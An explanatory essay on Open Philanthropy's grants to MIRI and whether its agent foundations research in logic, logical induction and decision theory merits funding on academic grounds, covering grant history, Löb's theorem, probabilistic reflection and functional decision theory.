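# Is basic research in logic and the foundations of agency worth funding without a near-term payoff? The case of the MIRI grants

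## What was funded, and what exactly is in dispute?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Through much of the 2010s, its researchers worked on problems in logic, philosophy and computer science, such as how to estimate the probability that an unproven mathematical statement is true, or how a reasoner can trust its own reasoning. They chose these problems because they expected AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and thought nobody yet knew how to make it safe. MIRI's largest funder from 2016 to 2020 was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

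In 2016, before it first funded MIRI's research, Open Philanthropy collected reviews of five recent MIRI results, and the reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its programme had little potential to reduce the risk from advanced AI, compared with other research it could support. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead, "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It gave another $14.1 million over the next four years.

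Hardly any of the reasons Open Philanthropy published in 2016 for funding MIRI concern the quality of the mathematics. It thought the negative verdict might be wrong, because few people were qualified to judge MIRI. It also thought that support for MIRI would bring more technical people, with less usual views, into a field that had very few. MIRI had written in depth about the difficulty of giving a machine the right values as early as 2001, and the advisers agreed that it deserved some money for that early work. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy saw a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one it felt would signal its attitude most accurately.

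Nearly all of this belongs to the AI-risk case for the grants, which is that the research may help prevent harm from advanced AI. There is also an academic case, which is that a grant contributes to logic, philosophy or computer science, judged by ordinary scholarly standards. Much of what MIRI published reads as basic research, which is done to understand something without a particular application in view, and which universities and science agencies regularly fund. MIRI did have a distant application in view, so the label fits its papers better than its motive. Open Philanthropy did not rest its grants on the academic case. The question here is whether somebody else could make that case without relying on a forecast about AI.

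### From advocacy to logic

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly wrote for the public, tried to interest intellectuals in AI safety and co-hosted the Singularity Summit conference. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the programme, with six supporting papers. In 2016 MIRI retitled the overview paper to include the words "agent foundations", to distinguish it from a second agenda on machine learning, and the programme kept the name. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of how an ideal reasoner and decision-maker would work, including one that is part of the world it reasons about. Some sources call much of it "highly reliable agent design".

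MIRI wanted a theoretical account of reasoning and acting in general, like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) recounts that Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before and a chess move does not. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by laying out the tree of all possible moves and replies and working backwards from the final positions. The tree is far too big to build, but a programmer who knows about it knows what a practical chess program is a shortcut for, and can explain why a given shortcut should work.

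The agenda covered six topics. Two were how to build a machine that accepts correction from its programmers and how a machine could learn what to value. The other four concerned reasoning and choice more generally.

Reasoning about oneself becomes a problem when a program is about to write a smarter program to replace it. The program cannot check in advance everything its successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It could instead try to argue more abstractly that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons in much the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. But results in logic from the 1930s show that a sufficiently strong formal system that reasons this way about itself contradicts itself.

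Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner knows but that it has not yet worked out, such as a distant digit of pi. Soares and Fallenstein picture a box with one chute at the top, two at the bottom, and a Rube Goldberg machine inside. An observer who does not know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability theory to bet on where a ball dropped in at the top will come out. An observer who has the full blueprint but no time to trace the ball's path is just as unsure, and here ordinary probability theory cannot help, because it assumes that a reasoner sees every consequence of what it knows.

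Decision theory is the study of which choice is rational given an agent's beliefs and preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. If it uses standard causal reasoning, it treats the copy's move as fixed, because neither player can affect the other, and it defects. But the copy will make the same move, so a program that took this into account would cooperate and do better. It is hard to write a general rule that does this and also works when the opponent runs the same procedure in another programming language, or makes the same move only 98% of the time.

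The last of the four concerns agents embedded in their environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller. He can model the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of it. Her own choice is one of the facts about it, and she is made of parts that can change or go wrong. Existing theories of rational action mostly describe agents like Alexei, although everyone who makes decisions is in Emmy's position.

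The boundaries between these areas are loose. Demski and Garrabrant divided the field differently, with separate headings for delegating tasks to a smarter agent and for keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. They treated all the areas as aspects of one problem.

### The grants and their scale

Open Philanthropy made four main grants to MIRI, which come to $14,606,250.

| Award | Sum | Term | Details |
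|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Renewal likely |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Yearly instalments of $1.25 million; meant to bring support to about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Includes a top-up in November 2019 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | With the rest of the 2019 grant, about 60% of MIRI's expected budgets for 2020 and 2021 |

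The increase in 2017 was due mostly to one very favourable review by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy added that it had by then made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It published less reasoning for the later grants. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) refers to the earlier pros and cons and reports that a committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant, which was larger than the other three combined.

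Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020), a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a smaller figure for 2020, $6,243,750. MIRI (2020) announced that the remaining $1.46 million would come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after Delo faced legal charges, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid the whole grant.

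MIRI grew quickly on this money. Its spending rose from $1.73 million in 2016 (MIRI 2017) to $2.1 million in 2017 and about $3.5 million in 2018 (MIRI 2018), then to around $6 million in 2019 (MIRI 2019). It peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, by MIRI's later count, which was more than four times the 2016 figure. A small university department might run on that sum, though MIRI's research team numbered only about 20 at the start of 2020.

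Open Philanthropy was never MIRI's only donor. In 2020 it supplied about two thirds of MIRI's income, and most of the rest came from individuals and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on AI risk. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports two later gifts. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who had already given $1.01 million in 2017, gave $15.6 million, more than all four Open Philanthropy grants combined. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the Ethereum blockchain, gave $4.4 million. MIRI is still well funded. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $10 million from Moskovitz, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $3.4 million from a fundraiser. By then, however, MIRI worked mainly on policy and public communication, so the recent gifts don't show that anyone wants to fund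 research in logic.

### General support

The three later grants were labelled "general support", so MIRI could decide how to use them. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to spend most of the 2017 grant on salaries for researchers, research engineers and support staff. The plans for 2019 also included a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Even the 2016 grant was for more than logic, since MIRI (2016) announced it as support for both the agent foundations agenda and the new machine learning agenda.

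MIRI's research was moving away from logic as its funding grew. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) said that about half of the team's time would go to the machine learning agenda. The next year MIRI opened a further set of research directions and planned to hire about ten people over two years, mostly software engineers. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) described the new work in general terms. The researchers were building software to test their intuitions and looking for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn. The update also announced that MIRI would keep most results internal. MIRI continued hiring for agent foundations, but much more slowly. It spent part of the unexpectedly large donations it received in 2017 on eight workshops, higher salaries and better offices.

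MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that the directions begun in 2017 had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that the main project among them had "largely failed". MIRI then scaled back its technical research, turned to communications and policy in 2023, and ended its agent foundations team in 2024.

It is unclear how much of the $14.6 million went to agent foundations. If MIRI kept to its plans, the share was about half at the start and smaller later, so a reasonable guess is less than half overall. In 2015, before Open Philanthropy gave anything, MIRI was already spending $1.65 million a year, nearly all of it from other donors, and agent foundations was its main research programme. If that work would have continued anyway, the grants mostly paid for MIRI's growth, which was largely in software. That probably understates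 what the grants added to agent foundations. *Embedded Agency*, several new mathematical frameworks and a decision theory paper accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy* all date from these years, and some of this work might not exist if MIRI had had a smaller budget.

A verdict on the MIRI grants is not a verdict on grants for logic, or the reverse, because the software project could have been a waste of money even if the logic was well worth funding. Secrecy adds to the difference. Unpublished work could still reduce AI risk if it taught the people who did it how to build safer systems, but it has almost no academic value because other scholars can't check it or build on it.

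### Three claims

Anyone who wants to defend the logic on academic grounds, with no forecast about AGI, needs three things to be true:

1. The work is good by academic standards.
2. Nobody else would have paid for it.
3. Its value does not depend on AGI being near.

In the claim about quality, "good" has to mean good for the price. Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that $500,000 a year was close to what it expected to give strong academic groups in the same area. It also said that it rated MIRI's research alone below theirs, but that MIRI's other contributions made up much of the difference.

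The claim about other funders concerns counterfactual value, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Funders often look for this in neglected problems, which receive little money and effort from others, and MIRI chose its problems partly on that basis. Soares and Fallenstein wanted "uncrowded" topics, so they left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because a lively community was already working on it. But a topic can be uncrowded because specialists overlooked it or because they looked at it and lost interest. The claim about other funders is also in some tension with the claim about quality, since the better the work is by ordinary academic standards, the more likely it seems that an ordinary academic funder would have supported it, unless the way those funders choose projects would have kept them from doing so.

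The claim about timing involves timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be until AGI or something comparably powerful exists. It can hold in two ways that are easy to confuse. Soares and Fallenstein expected their results to help whether smarter-than-human machines arrived in ten years or in one hundred, so their case doesn't depend on a near date, but it still depends on AI risk. The academic case must depend on neither. Soares gave up on the software project in 2020 partly because it was moving too slowly for a field "working under a deadline". A logician who simply wants to know how a reasoner can trust its own proofs has no deadline, and so no reason to stop when progress is slow, but does need a reason to find the question interesting even if nobody ever builds a smarter-than-human machine.

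## What did the research find out about logic and self-reference?

Logicians asked whether a reasoner can trust its own proofs long before anyone connected the question with AI. MIRI's work on this question starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and one that Martin Löb published in 1955. Both concern formal systems, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, so a system that can express facts about numbers can also express claims about its own proofs, such as "P is provable".

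Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem is more general. If a system proves "if P is provable, then P", which asserts only that its proofs of P can be trusted, then it also proves P. Gödel's result is the case where P is "0 = 1". A system that proved its own consistency would prove that 0 = 1 is not provable. It would therefore also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1.

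To prove this, let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P". Gödel had shown how to build sentences that refer to themselves like this. Assume that the system proves "if P is provable, then P", and reason inside it. Suppose S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. S and the fact that S is provable together yield P, so P is provable, and by the assumption P holds. The system has therefore proved "if S is provable, then P", which is S itself. So S is provable, and P follows.

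### Why an agent cannot vouch for its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to a program that designs its own replacement. Eliezer Yudkowsky is MIRI's co-founder. The aim was an agent that would approve the construction of a very similar agent, which would approve another, and so on, like identical tiles across a floor. The simplest design fails as follows:

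1. The agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but thinks faster and will find proofs that the first agent has not found.
3. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
4. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe.
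5. The agent still has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T allows that step only for actions that T can prove safe anyway. If T allowed it for all actions at once, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

The agent again has to check every action in advance, which it cannot do for a cleverer successor. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. One way around it is to give the successor a weaker system, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before, and eventually some program cannot approve any successor.

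The obstacle follows quickly from a known theorem in logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff added the design problem. A mathematician who trusts arithmetic will readily trust a colleague who uses the same arithmetic, but nobody had a formal account of a reasoner that does this. Their paper explores partial solutions in about 20,000 words. They developed it at two MIRI workshops and put it online as a draft.

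Later work has moved away from agents that rely on proof alone. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of that sort for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. Demski also co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, so this work is more a continuation of the programme than outside use of it.

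### A tower of self-trust

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Benya Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used HOL4 to work on part of the problem. HOL4 is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in higher-order logic (HOL). They implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", where φ stands for a statement in HOL. They had to add an assumption that HOL cannot prove, because Löb's theorem rules out the principle without one.

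The construction depends on a model of the formal system, which is a collection of mathematical objects of which all the system's axioms are true. If the system's rules are sound, everything it proves is also true in the model. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, had already described HOL within HOL and proved its rules sound. As MIRI explained when the new paper came out, Kumar had also shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory. Fallenstein and Kumar obtained the model of set theory from a simpler axiom. They then showed how to make φ mean the same thing inside and outside the model, so that if φ is true in the model, φ itself follows.

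The simpler axiom is that an inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size too large to reach by the usual ways of making bigger sets out of smaller ones. The sets below it form a complete universe for set theory, and that universe serves as the model. HOL cannot prove that such a cardinal exists, because it would then be proving its own consistency.

One inaccessible cardinal supports one layer of trust, and the software handles any number of layers. According to an outside expert in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), if HOL, as described inside HOL, can prove a statement by assuming *n* nested inaccessible cardinals, then the statement is true outside, provided that *n* + 1 of them exist. A program that has to survive ten rounds of replacement could start with an assumption strong enough for ten, approve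 a successor with enough for nine, and so on down. There can be any number of rounds, but the first program's assumption has to be strong enough for all of them. Fallenstein and Kumar also used an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to extend the method to model polymorphism, a technique meant for verifying systems that replace themselves.

The motivating example is an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Fallenstein and Kumar built only the new logical component for this. Their software contains a description of HOL's proof system, but apparently no program inside HOL that could check a proof from a proposed successor. They also did not try the method on an actual self-updating program. The external reviewer warned that the method might fail at scale in ways that are hard to predict. The reviewer also noted that specialists already knew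 that a system needs some kind of layering to check its own proofs, and had already used inaccessible cardinals to provide it. The working machinery and the link to self-updating software were new.

The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2015 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving, a usual venue for such work. There is little evidence of later use. SciSpace's page for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper shows the number 10, probably a citation count. Other researchers have clearly built on the earlier description of HOL that the paper extends. For example, *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, by Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, starts from that description, but the description came out of Kumar's collaboration with other computer scientists, not MIRI's programme.

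### Truth in probabilistic logic

Alfred Tarski proved a similar limit for truth in the 1930s. A consistent and sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth predicate, a formula True(φ) that holds exactly when φ does. With such a formula one could write the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is not.

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea of replacing truth with probability. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked it out at a MIRI workshop, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They started with an assignment ℙ that gives every sentence a probability. They then added a symbol P to the language to stand for that same assignment, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities. Their reflection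 principle is that for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

if *a* < ℙ(φ) < *b*, then ℙ(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

If the system assigns φ a probability strictly between two bounds, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies between them. The system therefore represents its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not necessarily exactly.

That small gap is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.5". If the system gave G a probability of 0.3, the reflection principle would require it to give probability 1 to the claim that G's probability lies between 0.2 and 0.4. That claim implies G, so G's probability would have to be 1. If the system gave G a probability of 0.7, it would have to give probability 1 to the claim that G's probability is above 0.6. That claim implies that G is false, so G's probability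 would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. At 0.5, the system gives probability 1 to the claim that G's probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower range around 0.5, but each range includes values on both sides of 0.5, so there is no contradiction.

Tarski's theorem still holds, because the language has no exact truth predicate, but Christiano and the others showed that something almost as useful is possible. They used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to compute it.

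The paper circulated as a draft, and Christiano presented it at Harvard's logic seminar in October 2013, as MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) records. Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), published in *The Review of Symbolic Logic*, cites the draft and develops a different treatment, based on a method that the philosopher Saul Kripke devised for truth. This treatment allows the probability of a troublesome sentence to stay partly undetermined. The draft contributed to a question that philosophers were already asking for their own reasons, and formal epistemologists have continued to study probabilities that apply to claims about themselves.

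### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result in logic is about logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates a problem with ordinary probability theory using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2, and probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly rational reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950, and philosophers including Ian Hacking proposed remedies in the 1960s.

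Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 75% on some day has to buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents that day. A slow process of deduction, which can be pictured as a theorem-proving program, adds proved statements to a growing list. The researchers ask which prices are reasonable before the proofs arrive.

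A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices, computable by a program, that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is a program that buys and sells each day based on the prices. It is efficient if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. On a given day, its holdings have a value under each assignment of truth and falsity to sentences that fits what the deductive process has established so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling, which means it can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

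Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. Once the proof appears, each new share is worth $1, so the trader's profits grow without limit and the prices fail the test. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, and a share in A costs 20 cents and a share in B costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility.

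The criterion is a weaker form of an old idea. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, called a Dutch book. But avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem can always win. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that bookmakers with limited computing power be unable to exploit the prices.

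They also proved that logical inductors exist, by constructing one. Their algorithm uses a list that includes every efficient trader. On day *n*, it combines the first *n* traders on the list into a single trading firm, with a spending limit on each trader and less weight on those further down. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true. The most the firm can gain is half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on, which never adds up to more than $1. If any trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, so no trader can.

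Prices that balance the market exist only because traders must respond smoothly to them. For the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", no price would balance the market if a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price. The rules require the trader to buy gradually less as the price rises, so that at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, it does neither. This allows Garrabrant and colleagues to apply another fixed-point theorem, and in this case a program can find prices close enough to the fixed point by brute-force search.

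### Betting on the digits of π

The digits of π show how the criterion constrains beliefs. Let the *n*th sentence be that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position comes from the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that the fourth digit in the series is far beyond the reach of any computer. Each sentence is easy to write down but takes an enormous amount of computation to check. Suppose also that no efficient method can pick out digits that are more or less likely than one in ten to be a 7.

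Suppose the market keeps pricing the *n*th sentence at 4 cents on day *n*. A trader buys a share, waits for the deductive process to settle it, and then buys another. After 1,000 shares it has spent $40 and collected about $100, because roughly one share in ten pays out. It never holds more than one unsettled share, and its profits grow without limit. If the price is 25 cents, the trader sells instead, taking in $250 on 1,000 shares and paying out about $100. A logical inductor cannot let either strategy profit for ever, so its price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* must approach 10 cents as *n* grows.

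Other traders keep the combined price of one share in each sentence, from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", close to $1, since exactly one of them will pay. If somebody found a fast way to predict these digits, a trader could use it, and prices would move towards $0 or $1 long before the slow calculation finished. Without such a method, each price stays near 10 cents, as a sensible person would bet, until the calculation settles the sentence.

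Similar arguments prove the other main theorems. The price of every sentence eventually settles down, because if it kept swinging, a trader could profit for ever by buying low and selling high. The final prices obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program can list a series of true theorems, the inductor's price for the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, even if the proofs grow so long that deduction falls further and further behind. If a sentence can be neither proved nor refuted, its final price is strictly between 0 and $1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could spend 50 cents on shares when it dropped below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it dropped below 25, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but would own more and more shares that might each be worth $1.

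Logical inductors also do well on questions about self-reference that agents relying on proof could not handle. An inductor for Peano arithmetic becomes confident that no proof below a given length leads to a contradiction, and that length can grow over time as fast as any computable function. It never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent in general. Its estimates of its own current probabilities become accurate. For a sentence like "this sentence's probability is below 80%", the probability it assigns approaches 80%, and no efficient trader can predict which side of 80% it will be on.

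A logical inductor also trusts its future self. On the assumption that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it gives that sentence a probability of at least about 95% now, even if it otherwise considers the sentence unlikely. Löb's theorem prevents a formal system from having the corresponding trust in its own proofs. The inductor avoids this obstacle because its trust is approximate and allows exceptions, so it can still expect its future self to be wrong about a paradoxical sentence. But an inductor only forms beliefs and makes no decisions, so this trust does not by itself produce an agent that can safely build its successor.

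### The limits of logical induction

All these guarantees concern the long run. If someone set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on the 23rd day, it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day. The π example has the same weakness, because the theorem doesn't limit how long the correction can take. The trader who corrects the price has to wait for each digit before betting again, and after the first few digits the wait would be far longer than the age of the universe.

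Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no program can compute, for every provable sentence, a day after which an inductor's probability will stay close to 1. Such a program would provide a general test of whether a statement is provable, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no such test exists. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime" and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It works through all sentences and all trading strategies by brute force, so no one can direct it to a particular question they want answered.

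None of this is unusual for a theory of ideal reasoning. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s describes a perfect forecaster that no computer could run, and Garrabrant and colleagues compare their work to it. Solomonoff's approach of consulting many predictors and giving more weight to the simple and accurate ones resembles methods now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical induction would be useful in a similar way and suggested trying a small set of simple traders in a narrow domain. In 2016 nobody had tested this, so the paper's usefulness for practical computing was unproven.

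Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Their algorithm has twelve of them, and ten of those follow from the single requirement that no efficient trader can exploit a computable market. The algorithm is not efficient, and it does not direct its effort to questions that matter for a decision. It is unclear whether it has two other properties, one of which is giving sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. It lacks the last property, which is that a reasoner who sees enough examples of a general rule should become certain of it. This is unavoidable, because Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can combine that property with some of the others on the list.

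The full paper runs to well over a hundred pages, and MIRI's *Revisions* lists four versions between September 2016 and December 2017. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account and appeared at TARK, an academic conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. Researchers outside MIRI have made some use of the idea. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University worked with Demski on a theory of rational choice that draws on logical induction, for agents facing bets on things like distant digits of π, and presented it at the same conference in 2023.

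Hardly any of the work described here can have come from the Open Philanthropy grants. The papers on successors, truth and HOL date from 2013 and 2015. Garrabrant and colleagues had circulated a draft of their paper by August 2016, and they acknowledge a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. These results are evidence of what Open Philanthropy could expect from MIRI when it began to fund the research, and they set a high standard for the research funded by the larger grants.

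## What did the research find out about decisions and agents?

When MIRI's researchers turned from belief to choice, they joined a debate philosophers had been having since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In the problem, an agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

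Evidential decision theory recommends the act that an agent would most like to learn it had done. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) calculate what each choice is worth. An agent who takes only box B can be 99% sure that it is full, which makes that choice worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent who takes both boxes can be 99% sure that box B is empty, which makes that choice worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only box B.

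Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. The money is already in box B or it isn't, and the agent's choice can't change that. If box B is full with probability *p*, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. So the theory recommends taking both, whatever *p* is. A good predictor foresees this, so people who follow the theory usually find box B empty.

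The evidential theory also gives bad advice in some cases. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes one in which a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1 million. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She then sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house is free of termites and the homeowner will pay, or the house has termites and the homeowner will refuse. For someone holding the letter, paying is excellent news because it means there are no termites, so the evidential theory recommends paying.

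But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Suppose that one house in ten has them and that the predictor never errs. Homeowners who would pay receive the letter whenever their house has no termites, so on average they lose 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900. Those who would refuse lose only $100,000 on average. The causal theory gets this case right because it considers only what an act causes, which is also why its followers end up with less money in Newcomb's problem.

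### Choosing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule that would do well in both cases. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, whereas under the causal theory it chooses the physical act that would. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would tell you nothing about the other. Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so her prediction is tied to the agent's decision in the way the calculators' answers are tied to each other. The presence of termites, like the color of the other calculator, doesn't depend on the decision. A follower of the functional theory therefore takes one box and refuses to pay for the letter.

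The three theories differ only in how they imagine an option. Each picks the act *a* with the highest expected value E of the outcome U, calculated as follows:

- evidential: E(U | act = *a*)
- causal: E(U | do(act = *a*))
- functional: E(U | do(output of my procedure = *a*))

The bar means "given the news that". The *do* operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates only what depends on it.

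In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the functional theory leads to a different choice from both of its rivals. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent promises to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine there. She can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether a promise is sincere. For the agent, being left behind is as bad as losing $1 million.

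Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so a follower of the causal theory keeps the money. A follower of the evidential theory also keeps it, because it is already safe and would learn from paying only that it was $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so they can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there 99 times in 100, an expected loss of $990,000. A follower of the functional theory treats its payment in the city and the driver's judgement in the desert as depending on the same procedure, so it pays. Its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. It behaves as if it had signed a binding contract to pay, which the other two agents would gladly sign in the desert if someone offered one.

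The idea had predecessors, including the philosopher David Gauthier's work on rational promise-keeping. It came most directly from Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory of 2009 and Yudkowsky's "timeless" version of 2010. Soares and Levinstein write that the idea developed largely through unpublished dialogue.

### A journal article and a rejection

Soares and Levinstein's paper takes its title from a puzzle in which Death tells you in Damascus that he will come for you tomorrow. He has perfectly predicted where you will be and has already written down whether he will look in Damascus or Aleppo. You value your life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Since Death will find you either way, you may as well stay and save the dollar, which is the right choice under both the evidential and functional theories.

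Under the causal theory, the better choice keeps changing. If you are 90% sure that you will stay, Death is probably in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. But once you lean towards fleeing, Death is probably in Aleppo, and staying looks better. In one leading version of the theory, your confidence settles at a 50.05% chance of staying. Soares and Levinstein take this to mean that you toss a nearly fair coin, die either way, and waste a dollar on fleeing about half the time.

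The paper went to the Formal Epistemology Workshop in 2017, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version as Levinstein and Soares (2020). A vote mentioned in MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) had ranked the journal second in philosophy for quality. Levinstein was an academic philosopher, and the article is the clearest sign that MIRI's decision theory could meet ordinary scholarly standards.

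The longer paper by Yudkowsky and Soares did worse. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed it for another journal and then published the objections in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz reports recommending another round of major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one. Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, neglected similar proposals, made mistakes about the rival theories and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments. Schwarz still believed that it could probably have been published after more work.

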